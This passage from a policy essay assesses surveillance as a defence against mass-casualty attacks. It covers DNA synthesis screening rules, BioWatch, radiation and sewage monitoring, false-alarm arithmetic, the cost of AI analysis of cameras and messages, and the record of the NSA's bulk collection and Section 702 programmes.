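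Imperfect screening can still be worth its price. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such ratio depends heavily on how likely an attack is and how many attacks screening would stop, and nobody knows either number well. But a large catastrophe is so costly that even a small reduction in its probability can justify the cost of a modest programme.

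### Who must screen at the end of 2026

The United States has the strongest rules, though they cover only part of its market. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced the 2024 framework with a policy that will take full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, so inspectors will no longer have to rely on companies' own claims about it. Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible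 for up to five years.

The policy also covers new benchtop machines, which print DNA in the laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. Apart from limited offline use, these machines will have to run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, which do an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens. Suppliers that also sell to laboratories the policy covers may decide to screen everybody, but they don't have to. A future administration could also withdraw the policy. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the whole market. In GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), scientists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening.

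*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, gives experts' reactions to the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will get the money to do the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy does not cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists have many other ways to alter DNA. Of the tests for a checkpoint, the third is therefore the one synthetic DNA is most likely to fail.

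The European Union does not yet require screening, but the Biotech Act that the European Commission presented in December 2025 would oblige everyone who makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to screen, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. Health ministers first debated it in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive and opens discussions*. National laws vary in the meantime. France has added synthetic DNA to its lists of controlled pathogens and toxins but, as *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes, has not told providers how to screen for it.

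Britain's guidance, issued in October 2024, is voluntary. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that ministers were considering a law, possibly an amendment to existing legislation.

American rules may have more influence abroad than their legal scope suggests. The United States buys 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign companies have to comply if they want to sell to federally funded American customers. China has no national policy on screening, but BGI and other large Chinese providers have joined the international consortium. But a plotter needs only one company that has no interest in American customers.

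### Checking people who already have the pathogen

DNA screening would not stop someone whose laboratory already has the organism. In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. After years of investigation, the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland who had worked on anthrax vaccines for two decades. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could bring charges, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Research Council committee found that the science alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

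If the FBI was right, the attacker was Ivins, who had the training, the material and a legitimate reason to handle it. The warning signs were outside his work. A panel of mainly psychiatric experts later reviewed his medical records and concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. The people who controlled access had not gathered this information, though it existed.

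American law now requires anyone with access to the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, which it calls select agents, to pass an FBI security risk assessment. The FBI looks for criminal convictions, certain immigration problems and other legal grounds for exclusion, and repeats the check at least every three years. Ivins had no criminal conviction, so this check might well have cleared him. For the highest-risk agents, laboratories must also assess a person's suitability before granting access and keep reassessing it afterwards, partly by asking colleagues to report worrying behaviour.

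This is continuous monitoring of people, but only of some thousands, who know about it when they take the job. It is easier to justify than a camera in every home. It still burdens the people monitored, and it may reduce safety, because a scientist who expects to lose access after seeing a psychiatrist has a reason not to see one.

The checks also cover only registered laboratories, so a government has to find an illegal laboratory before it can vet anyone who works there. Mehta and Hopkins mention one that federal agents discovered near Las Vegas.

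### Sampling city air: BioWatch

The US Department of Homeland Security started BioWatch in 2003 to detect biological attacks. Its machines draw outdoor air through filters in more than 30 cities. Someone collects each filter, usually after 24 hours, and takes it to a laboratory, which tests it for genetic material from a short list of pathogens. Dunbar, Pillai and colleagues (2018), in *Perspective on Improving Environmental Monitoring of Biothreats*, say that results usually arrive 12 to 36 hours after the filter captures the particles. Anthrax and similar diseases generally take days to cause symptoms, so this delay could still leave time to hand out antibiotics.

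BioWatch identifies no one, so it intrudes on privacy about as little as monitoring can, but its reliability is a problem. The wind may carry a cloud of spores past a sampler or dilute it below the level the laboratory can detect. Brodsky, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, described official findings that the samplers were often several miles apart and that staff had mishandled filters. The system may also miss toxins such as ricin, because it looks for genetic material, which a purified toxin need not contain. It also can't identify a pathogen that isn't on the list it tests for.

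Between 2003 and 2012, BioWatch produced 149 false positives, more than one a month. The main difficulty is that the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularaemia live in American soil and water, and have harmless relatives that give much the same test results. In September 2005, the samplers detected tularaemia bacteria around the National Mall in Washington at a level too low to threaten health.

Health officials cannot give antibiotics to a city every time this happens, since some people would have serious reactions. Dunbar and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of alarm. After a "detect-to-warn" alarm, doctors look out for the disease, and the first patients confirm whether there has been an attack. A "detect-to-treat" alarm justifies treating healthy people at once. It requires positive results from several places, evidence that the organism is alive and an estimate of where people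 inhaled it. BioWatch provides only detect-to-warn alarms, partly because a day on a dry filter kills many of the organisms that a laboratory would want to grow.

Dunbar and colleagues put the cost at $87 million a year for about 600 collectors, or roughly $400 per collector per day. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, estimated that covering the whole country would cost $10–15 billion.

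The department hoped that automatic sensors would solve both problems. It wanted machines that could run unattended for a month with fewer than one false positive in ten million analyses, and planned to install them between 2009 and 2012. It cancelled that effort in 2014. The following year the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department lacked reliable information even about what the existing system could detect. In 2021 the GAO found that a second attempt to replace the system had also run into technical difficulties.

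Dunbar and colleagues record the discussions of 39 specialists who in 2018 advised giving up city-wide monitoring. The specialists would put sensors inside buildings first and at special events second. Indoors, there is less wind to disperse an airborne release, and the staff know who was in the building. This is a sensible use of the technology, but it protects only the places where someone has thought to install sensors.

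### Radiation detectors

Detectors can find radioactive material before an attack by the radiation it emits. A radiation portal is a pair of tall panels that measures gamma rays and neutrons as a lorry or container passes between them, and it gives a result within seconds. American customs officers use portals to scan nearly all the cargo that enters by land and sea. In the mid-2000s the GAO put the price of a standard portal at about $55,000, excluding installation and staffing.

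A portal detects radiation but cannot show why it is there. Cat litter, ceramic tiles and bananas are all slightly radioactive, so officers spend much of their time on harmless loads. A hospital radiation source that might be used in a dirty bomb is usually easy to detect unless it is well shielded. Highly enriched uranium, the material that would do the most damage, is much harder to detect because it emits little radiation and ordinary metal absorbs much of that.

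SIGMA, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, used a network of mobile detectors instead of a fixed gate. In a 2016 test, volunteers walked around Washington with about a thousand pocket-sized detectors that sent their readings and positions to a central map. DARPA said the devices would cost $400 each in large orders. Many weak readings along a street can reveal a moving source that a single detector might miss, and a plotter can't plan a route around detectors that move.

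The network has to track the people who carry its detectors, so it works best with those whose employers already record their movements, such as police officers on patrol. A patient who has recently had a thyroid treatment or a heart scan can also set off a detector, and then has to explain the procedure to a police officer.

A later version, SIGMA+, added detection of chemical, biological and explosive threats. Radiation detection remains the most promising part for prevention, because the other threats mostly lack a signal that can be detected so long before the harm occurs.

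### Testing sewage

Infected people shed viruses and bacteria into the sewers, often before they see a doctor and sometimes without ever feeling ill. One sample from a treatment works can cover hundreds of thousands of people and costs about the same as one covering a few thousand. During the COVID-19 pandemic many countries tested sewage for the coronavirus, and levels often rose days before reported cases did.

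Most of these tests look for a pathogen that the laboratory has chosen in advance. Metagenomic sequencing reads a large random selection of the genetic fragments in a sample, so it can find an organism nobody was looking for, including an engineered one. This avoids one of BioWatch's worst weaknesses. However, almost all the genetic material in sewage comes from gut bacteria and other harmless sources, so few of the fragments it reads will come from a dangerous pathogen.

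Suppose that when one person in a thousand has a new virus, one genetic fragment in 100 million in a sample comes from it. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments will find about ten from the virus. It would have to read ten billion, at roughly ten times the cost, to find ten when only one person in 10,000 is infected. If infections double every three days, that would detect the virus about ten days earlier. Reading a billion fragments costs thousands of dollars, so a government could afford to do it every week at some large treatment works and airports, but not everywhere.

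Someone also has to recognise the fragments as dangerous. This is fairly easy when they come from a known virus with a suspicious insertion, but harder when they come from an organism unlike any in the databases, which may at first appear only as a sequence that becomes steadily more common.

How well sewage testing protects privacy depends largely on where the samples come from and what data is kept. A sample from a whole city identifies nobody, but smaller samples come closer to individuals. In August 2020 the University of Arizona found the coronavirus in the sewage from one dormitory, tested the 311 people who lived or worked there and found two who were infected without symptoms. This may well have prevented an outbreak, but a landlord or a police force could use the same method to detect drug use in a building. Sequencing also picks up human DNA, which a careful laboratory deletes before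 it stores or shares the data.

### Using watches and phones as disease sensors

A smartwatch can measure heart rate, temperature and sleep, which may change before the wearer feels ill. In *Wearables-Based Disease Surveillance*, Stanish, Valentine and colleagues designed a network for SIGMA+ that uses these changes. When a volunteer's readings depart from their usual pattern, an app advises a test at a pharmacy or clinic. The test is necessary because a watch cannot distinguish anthrax from influenza. The alert and the test result go to a shared platform, where officials can see whether alerts are clustering.

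In the designers' computer models, a network covering 5–25% of the population detected seasonal influenza 5–14 days earlier than ordinary public health reporting, and an anthrax attack about one day earlier. That day matters because antibiotics against anthrax work best before symptoms become severe. Prototype software has detected influenza before symptoms in volunteers whom researchers deliberately infected, and Marion County, Indiana, has had a pilot network, but neither shows how well a network would work across a whole city during a real attack.

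The cost depends mainly on who buys the watches. Equipping 5% of a city of two million would cost $20 million at an assumed $200 per watch, not counting tests or staff. If people join with watches they already own, the network is cheaper but will probably miss poorer neighbourhoods.

Of all these sensors, wearables reveal the most about individuals. The design removes names before an alert leaves the phone, but it keeps the wearer's location and demographic details. Officials who tried the idea in exercises said they would want GPS tracking, including past locations, for cases that need investigation. A record of where someone sleeps and works is usually enough to identify them without a name. Possible users include the police as well as health departments. Stanish and colleagues stress voluntary participation, minimal data and strong safeguards, and recognise that some people will refuse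 because they distrust the technology. The network needs only 5% of the population to take part, so it can let them refuse.

### What a warning after release can achieve

Apart from radiation detectors, the sensors described here detect a biological attack only after it has begun. BioWatch needs spores in the air, and sewage tests and watches need infected people. These sensors can reduce the number of deaths, but they don't remove the means of attack, and they can't detect a plotter who hasn't yet released anything. Replacing Bostrom's Panopticon with sensors alone therefore means giving up on prevention.

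With a contagious disease, though, most of the victims may be people the attacker never reached directly. If infections double every three days, a warning nine days earlier comes when only an eighth as many people are infected. Isolation, masks and vaccines can then prevent most of the deaths, even after a release. Early warning helps most when a disease spreads unnoticed. HIV circulated for decades before doctors described the first cases of AIDS in 1981, and today's sequencing might have found it years earlier.

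SARS spread to many countries in 2002 and 2003, infecting about 8,000 people and killing nearly 800, before health authorities ended the epidemic without a vaccine by tracing contacts and isolating patients. They succeeded partly because people with SARS were most infectious when they were already visibly ill. COVID-19 spread before symptoms appeared. Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome by mid-January 2020, but most governments did too little in the following weeks to contain it. An attacker could also release a pathogen in several cities at once, which would use up much of the time gained by an early warning.

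## Calculating alarms, staff and cost

To catch plotters before they attack, a government has to search people or their records, and nearly everyone it searches will be innocent. Anyone can estimate whether such a search is workable by multiplying a few numbers.

### How many alarms are real

The base rate is the share of the population that is plotting. The detection rate is the share of real plotters that the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent people it flags in a stated period, here a year. If *b*, *d* and *f* stand for these three rates, then

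share of alarms that are real = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The first bracket counts the plotters whom the system flags, and the second counts everybody it flags.

Suppose a country has 300 million people and, as Bostrom guesses, about one person in a million would commit mass murder given the means. Suppose also that all 300 are plotting in the same year, and that the system flags 99% of them and 0.1% of innocent people. It would raise 297 true alarms and about 300,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

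A better detection rate would hardly change this, because even perfect detection would add only three true alarms. The false positive rate matters far more. If it fell to 0.01%, about one alarm in 100 would be real.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a year is a demanding standard, since an innocent person would set off an alarm only once in a thousand years on average. Suppose that every ten seconds, software classifies what the wearer of one of Bostrom's "freedom tags" is doing. It would make about 3.2 million classifications a year, so to meet the standard it could raise only one false alarm in about three billion classifications.

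### The chance of missing nobody

Discussions of false alarms often leave out the plotters a system misses. A system that detects 99% of plotters will miss three of the 300 on average, and has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of catching them all. To have a 90% chance of catching them all, it has to detect about 99.965% of plotters (0.9^(1/300)), missing roughly one in 2,850. Worldwide, a 99% system would miss about 80 of Bostrom's roughly 8,000 willing attackers.

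If the plotters are spread over time, at 30 a year, the chance of a year without a miss rises to 74%, but the chance of ten such years in a row is again about 5%.

These figures assume that one plotter's escape makes another's no more or less likely. In practice, escapes may be linked. If the 300 plotters worked in 60 groups of five, and arresting one member always exposed the others, the system would miss a group only if it missed all five people, which would almost never happen. But if plotters learned the same trick from a website, the system might miss most of them. Lone attackers could learn the trick too, and they have no accomplices whose arrest would expose them.

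A missed plotter may also fail. If one in ten of those who escape detection succeeds, the chance of a year without a successful attack is about 74%. Stopping 297 plotters out of 300 would be a great success against ordinary bombs, but a 26% chance of a successful attack every year would be unacceptable if the weapon were a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release.

### Adding a second review

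A sensible agency would review each alarm before sending detectives. Suppose this review passes on to detectives 95% of the flagged plotters and 1% of the flagged innocent people.

| | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 297 | 282 |
| False alarms | About 300,000 | About 3,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |
| Plotters missed so far | 3 | 18 |
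| Chance that nobody has escaped | About 5% | About 1 in 100 million |

The review makes the alarms far more useful, but it lets six times as many plotters through. If the agency kept more of the doubtful cases, it would miss fewer plotters but have to investigate more innocent people.

Bostrom mentions that frightened states might take the extreme step of locking up anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, has a greater than 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. People flagged at the first stage fall well below that threshold, but those still flagged after the second stage are well above it. Under this policy, the state would imprison 282 plotters and about 3,000 innocent people, while 18 plotters would remain free. That is about 11 innocent people for every plotter imprisoned. Bostrom thinks the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred for every plotter after the loss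 of a few great cities.

### How many investigators

If each of the 300,000 first-stage alarms takes ten hours to investigate, the total is three million hours. At 1,700 working hours a year, that requires about 1,800 investigators, which a large country could easily afford.

But if the system flags 0.1% of people each day instead of each year, it raises about 110 million alarms a year and needs about 640,000 investigators, approaching the number of police officers in the United States. If the false alarms fell at random, nearly a third of the population would set off at least one a year. A false positive rate therefore means little without the period it covers.

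The ten hours are an assumption too. A telephone call may settle one case in minutes, while another may need a surveillance team for weeks. If a person can do the second review in 20 minutes, and only the cases still unresolved after it take ten hours, the estimate of 1,800 investigators falls to about 80 and the estimate of 640,000 falls to about 28,000.

### The case against data mining

Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argued that this kind of search would never find terrorists. Jonas was an engineer at IBM and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Predictive data mining looks for patterns in records and uses them to predict what people will do. It works for credit card fraud because companies can learn from many thousands of known frauds a year. Major terrorist attacks happen every few years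 and differ from each other, so software has no common pattern to learn.

An agency could look for anything unusual instead. But most people are unusual in some way, and terrorists could avoid attention by behaving as normally as possible.

Retailers have far more data than any counterterrorism agency, yet well over 90% of the people they target by mail don't buy anything. Each wasted letter costs the retailer about a dollar. By contrast, a search of the American population that was 99% accurate would flag about three million innocent people, leaving investigators less time for real leads.

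Jonas and Harper also describe a search that Hank Asher, who owned the data company Seisint, ran soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Asher used ethnicity, religion and other characteristics to look for people who might be linked to terrorists, and listed the 1,200 he considered most threatening. Five of the 19 hijackers were on the list. Jonas and Harper consider the search a failure because more than 99% of the list was wrong, even though the hijackers' identities and methods were already known.

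The arithmetic is more favorable than this suggests. About one person in 15 million was a hijacker, compared with one in 240 on Asher's list, and seven investigators spending ten hours on each name could have checked the whole list in a year. The more serious objection is that Asher compiled the list in hindsight, knowing what kind of people he was looking for, and still missed 14 of the hijackers.

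Jonas and Harper would start from known suspects and follow their connections, which is targeted surveillance. By late August 2001 two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, were on a government watchlist. Al-Hazmi's address was in the San Diego telephone directory, and the hijackers shared homes, telephone numbers and payment cards. The FBI gave the search for al-Mihdhar to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and allowed him 30 days to open a case. More effort on that search might have stopped the attacks without any new technology. But targeted surveillance needs a known suspect, and a lone attacker may have no connection to one.

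In *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a committee of the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, also concluded that identifying terrorists automatically through data mining was not feasible and should not be a goal of technology development. The committee wanted agencies to evaluate whether their programmes were effective and lawful before deploying them and regularly afterwards.

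### Better models and combined signals

Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, answered Jonas and Harper before a Senate committee. He accepted that a single search would produce mostly false alarms. In his example, a 99.9% accurate test applied to 300 million people, 3,000 of them plotters, gave about 100 false alarms for every true one. But he called it naive to assume that an agency would run only one test on one database and then act against everyone it flagged. He argued that a real system would choose a group in which plotters are more common and apply several tests in turn.

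Combining tests helps because each test that flags a person multiplies the odds that the person is a plotter by *d* ÷ *f*. In the illustration above, the first stage multiplies the odds by 990 and the second by 95, which turns odds of one to a million into about one to 11. A third test as good as the second would make most of the remaining alarms real. The odds multiply this way only if the tests' errors are unrelated. A microbiologist who works at night, orders unusual DNA and reads about epidemics could be flagged by all three tests for the same innocent reason.

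Monitoring a smaller group also raises the share of alarms that are real, but it misses plotters outside the group. Suppose 300,000 people have advanced laboratory skills and 30 of the 300 plotters are among them. A single test with the original error rates would flag about 30 plotters and 300 innocent people, so one alarm in 11 would be real without a second review. The other 270 plotters would never be monitored.

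Taipale's answer to the lack of past attacks to learn from was that terrorists often do more common things first, such as stealing identities, moving money or acquiring weapons. Software can learn to recognise each of these and look for people who do several. He also thought plotters could give themselves away by trying to evade detection. British forces in Northern Ireland, for example, watched the side roads near roadblocks for drivers who turned off to avoid being stopped.

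Taipale proposes finding missed plotters by tracing their links to those the system catches. He cites research models in which this approach greatly reduced false alarms while missing almost nobody, though he says real systems need more research. But he assumes that an attack large enough to threaten a nation still requires some organisation. That was reasonable in 2007, but the case for pervasive monitoring rests on the fear that one person will be able to carry out such an attack alone. Someone who works in his own laboratory, under his own name and with money from his own salary, may commit none of the earlier crimes and have no accomplices for investigators to trace.

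The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Taipale points out that Jonas himself had written that data mining can be quite useful for deciding which of many existing leads to pursue first. They mainly disagree about whether software can find a plotter when investigators have no lead.

### Testing a detector when plots are rare

Engineers can measure a system's false positive rate quite accurately by running it on a large number of ordinary people, because nearly all of them are innocent. They also need to run it on plotters to measure its detection rate.

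Suppose a detector recognises all of 20 past plots. A detector that catches only 86% of plots would do the same about 5% of the time (0.86^20), so the test shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is above about 86%. Showing a rate above 99% with the same confidence would take about 300 plots without a miss, and showing a rate above 99.965% would take about 8,500. Records of terrorism since 1970 contain only a few dozen attacks with biological agents, far too few for either test. Known plots are also a biased sample, because the best-hidden ones may never come to light.

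Agencies can ask "red teams" to think like attackers and stage imitation plots. This gives them as many test cases as they want, but it measures only how well the system finds plots its testers can imagine. Secrecy makes outside checks even harder. Harper (2007) told senators that it was difficult even to find out which security programmes used data mining, let alone whether it worked.

Recent AI has weakened one of Jonas and Harper's arguments. Large language models are already trained on a great deal of information about how people behave, so they do not need thousands of past plots to learn from. An officer can describe what to look for. Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, quotes a Financial Times report on intelligence officers who search video for two men handing over a bag, or for a vehicle with a fresh coat of paint. Older tools offered only a few dozen preset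 searches. The new searches are easy to write, but they may not be accurate, and there are still too few real plots to test them on.

### What it costs to have AI do the watching

Until recently, labour was a major limit on how closely a state could watch people. In East Germany, 1% of the population served as informants in addition to the secret police's full-time staff, according to Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026). Schneier (2023), in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they talk to, from spying, which finds out what they say. Computers made surveillance cheap, and he expected AI to do the same for spying.

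The United States has about 100 million security cameras. Watching one camera around the clock takes about five full-time workers, so watching all of them would take more than 500 million people, or about 26 million if each worker could follow 20 screens. This is why there can be cameras everywhere with nobody watching what they record, as Ball (2026) notes of London in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*.

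AI models could monitor them for far less money. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a model processes one frame from each camera every ten seconds, that each frame takes 1,000 tokens (the units AI companies charge by), and that a million tokens cost ten cents. That comes to about $315 a year per camera, or roughly $30 billion for the whole country. He also assumes that the price of a given level of ability falls tenfold every year, which would reduce the bill to $3 billion in 2027 and $300 million in 2028.

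Other estimates are roughly similar. Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, estimates a price of roughly ten cents per hour of video, or about $880 a year for a camera that runs continuously. He also cites a calculation that a model could analyse 68,000 photographs for $1.68. At that rate, analysing one frame every ten seconds would cost about $80 a year.

Human labelling is far more expensive. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) repeats a 2022 estimate of $630 million for one month of video from 100 cameras. Patel's assumptions give about $2,600 for the same cameras, although human labellers would presumably examine many more frames.

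Messages are cheaper to monitor than video. O'Reilly's *Job for 2027 Senior Director of Million-Dollar Regexes* describes a company that checks a million documents a day, each about 50,000 characters long. This would cost nearly $6 million a year with OpenAI's GPT-5 and about $230,000 with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. At those prices, if 300 million people each wrote 20,000 characters a day (several thousand words), a government could check everything they wrote for about $28 million a year with GPT-5 Nano, or about $660 million with GPT-5. Encryption would still keep it from obtaining many of the messages.

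An AI costs more if it handles messages as an assistant does instead of just scanning them. Tunguz (2026), in *What Would AI Email Cost?*, estimates that handling one person's email costs $22–130 a month with the most advanced models, but says smaller models can make it up to 100 times cheaper.

### Memory makes monitoring more expensive

Most of these prices are for a model that judges each frame or message once. A plot may become visible only when someone compares many small events over several months. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) gives cost formulas for two kinds of monitor. The reading cost grows in proportion to the length of the conversation if the monitor reads each message once, and with the square of the length if it rereads the whole conversation after each new message. After 1,000 messages of equal length, the second monitor has read about 500 times as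 much text as the first.

For video, the increase would be greater. A camera that sends a frame every ten seconds produces 8,640 a day, and a model that looked back over the day so far with each new frame would process more than 4,000 times as many frames as one that looked only at the new one. Engineers building a national system would instead have the model keep short summaries or look back only occasionally, which takes much less computation but may lose details that matter later.

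### Checking Bostrom's $140 a year

Bostrom writes that if monitoring one person for a year cost about $140, the Panopticon could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output. This is still true, though only just. For about 8.3 billion people the bill would be $1.16 trillion, and world output in 2026 is somewhere around $120–125 trillion at market exchange rates. (In 2019, when the paper came out, it would have been slightly more than 1%.)

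However, the $140 is an assumption about future prices. At Patel's 2026 prices, analysing one camera per person costs more than twice as much. That excludes the devices, data connections and staff, and a freedom tag has several cameras. If prices fall tenfold in a year, the same analysis will cost about $32, well within Bostrom's budget.

Staff costs depend mainly on false alarms. If an investigator costs $100,000 a year, including overheads, the 1,800 investigators in the first illustration would cost each of the 300 million inhabitants 60 cents a year. The 640,000 in the second would cost each inhabitant $213 a year, which is more than Bostrom's entire budget.

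Bostrom adds that at $140 the Panopticon would probably save money overall, because it would nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes. A government that promised to use it only against mass murder would give up most of that saving.

### What falling prices do not solve

Ball argues that universal surveillance is now purely a question of policy and budgets. This is nearly right about collecting and reading information, but a government that can read everything cheaply still needs a way to tell which alarms are real. Cheap reading may even increase the number of false alarms, because an agency that can afford to check everybody every ten seconds has far more chances to be wrong than one that checks them once a year.

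More capable models should also make fewer mistakes, and they can do part of the investigation. Models can already match anonymous accounts to named people. In MIT Technology Review's *How LLMs could supercharge mass surveillance in the US*, Nico Dekens, who works for an intelligence software company, says that in practice they do "what a competent investigator would do". If AI reduced the human work on each alarm from ten hours to one, the number of investigators needed would fall from 640,000 to 64,000.

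Using AI for both the first alarm and the review is risky because two copies of the same model, or two models with similar training, may make the same mistake about the same person. The review therefore adds less than the odds calculation suggests. Human reviewers could catch some of these mistakes, but with thousands of false alarms for every real one, they may start to dismiss every alarm.

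## Checking what bulk data collection and cameras have caught

Governments have run bulk collection programmes and camera networks for decades, so there are real results to compare with the calculations, though they are easy to misread. After Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed several of its secret programmes in June 2013, President Obama said they had averted at least 50 threats. One of these programmes was the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. But when a senator asked the NSA's director how many terrorist activities would have continued without it, the director agreed with a deputy's count of one, according to Bergen, Sterman and colleagues (2014) in *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?*

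The two numbers measure different things. "At least 50" included any contribution, however small, from several programmes. Judging such a figure requires knowing whether the programme led investigators to a plot they did not know about or only added detail about a suspect they already had, and whether informants, tips or ordinary warrants would have exposed the plot in time. It also helps to know who did the counting, because the agencies that hold the evidence usually want to keep the programme.

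### The American telephone records programme

The NSA began collecting telephone records in bulk in late 2001 on the president's authority. From 2006 it relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, with the approval of a secret court. Some telephone companies handed over nearly all their call records every day. Each record gave the two numbers and the date, time and length of the call, but not what anyone said. The agency kept the records for five years.

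Before an analyst could search the phone records, one of 22 designated officials had to find reasonable suspicion that a particular number was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then look up that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and their contacts in turn. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a single search would cover about a million numbers.

After Snowden's disclosures, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency whose five members can read classified files, reviewed the programme. Its chairman presented the findings to Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014). The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one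 previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

That suspect was Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego taxi driver who sent $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabaab. Bergen and colleagues point out that the FBI waited two months after the NSA's tip before tapping his telephone, although officials had defended the programme as a way to save time.

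More often, the records gave the FBI more contacts of people it was already investigating, and these largely duplicated what its own agents had gathered. The records also helped show that some foreign plots had no American connection.

Two of the board's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented from this assessment. Rappler quotes Cook as saying that the programme "should be modified" but need not end. She argued that investigators seldom stop a plot with one tool, and that the records could help them decide which leads to pursue first, check intelligence from other sources and gain some reassurance when a search found nothing. Brand thought the board should also consider what the programme might do in a future emergency. On this view, the programme's value is cumulative, and counting foiled plots will miss most of it.

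The dissenters are right about how investigations work. After an attack abroad, for instance, quickly learning that the attackers had no American contacts could free many agents for other work. But the FBI could already demand a particular suspect's records from the telephone company. The case for collecting everybody's records therefore depends on the extra speed and reach of a single database, and the board found little that required either.

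Congress replaced the programme in 2015. Under the new one, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could obtain only those within two steps of a court-approved number. The NSA still collected 434 million records about more than 19 million telephone numbers under 14 court orders in 2018, according to PCLOB, or nearly 1.4 million numbers per order.

The board reviewed this successor in 2020, and *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020) gives the results for 2015 to 2019. The NSA issued 15 intelligence reports that drew on the records, and only two contained information the FBI did not already have. After one, agents vetted a person and took no further action, and after the other they opened a foreign intelligence investigation. The New York Times put the programme's cost at $100 million, or about $50 million for each of those two reports. The NSA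 suspended the programme in early 2019 because it had trouble complying with the rules.

Both programmes searched outwards from a number already under suspicion. Their poor record does not directly test software that looks for plotters without any lead, but it is discouraging because following a suspect's contacts should be easier. A scientist working alone might have had five years of calls in the first database without coming within three steps of a suspect. If the scientist did come that close, their number would have been one of perhaps a million.

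### Section 702: watching chosen foreigners

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has a much better record. It lets the NSA target foreigners outside the United States and requires American companies such as Google to hand over those people's messages. A court approves the rules each year but not the individual targets. Savage and Barnes (2026) reported in The New York Times that the program had 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 a year earlier.

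This is targeted surveillance on a huge scale, and it also captures the messages of Americans who write to a target. The oversight board does not consider it bulk collection, since an analyst must have a reason to choose each target.

In 2014 the board examined individual cases. The Washington Times (2014) reported that Section 702 had supported an existing investigation in about 20 of them, and in about 30 had been "the initial catalyst" that led to unknown terrorists or plots. Those 30 or so cases are the best evidence here that reading people's communications can uncover an unknown plot. Of all the cases examined, SecurityWeek reports that about 40 concerned plots and operatives abroad and about 15 had a link to the United States. Together they produced well over 100 arrests.

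One plotter the NSA found this way was Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The agency was monitoring an al-Qaeda email account in Pakistan when Zazi wrote to it for help with explosives. Officials later gave some of the credit to telephone records, which had turned up a number used by Zazi's accomplice, Adis Medunjanin. Evidence submitted to the Senate Judiciary Committee indicates that by then the FBI had been following Zazi for about two days, and that investigators may already have known of Medunjanin. Bergen and colleagues think the NSA's overall role in the case has been exaggerated. But the email was a valuable lead, even if the telephone records contributed almost nothing.

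The government's more recent examples are harder to assess. The US Intelligence Community's *FISA 702* (2026), a fact sheet, credits Section 702 with helping to stop an ISIS-inspired attack on a European concert. Savage and Barnes identify the concert as a Taylor Swift show in Austria in 2024, and note that the CIA declassified the programme's role while the administration was lobbying Congress to renew the law. The plot was specific and the police stopped it before anyone died, but outsiders cannot tell whether the Austrian police would have stopped it without American help.

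The fact sheet also states that 63% of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025 contained information from Section 702. This shows that officials use the programme constantly, but an article would count even if all it took from Section 702 was one minor detail available elsewhere.

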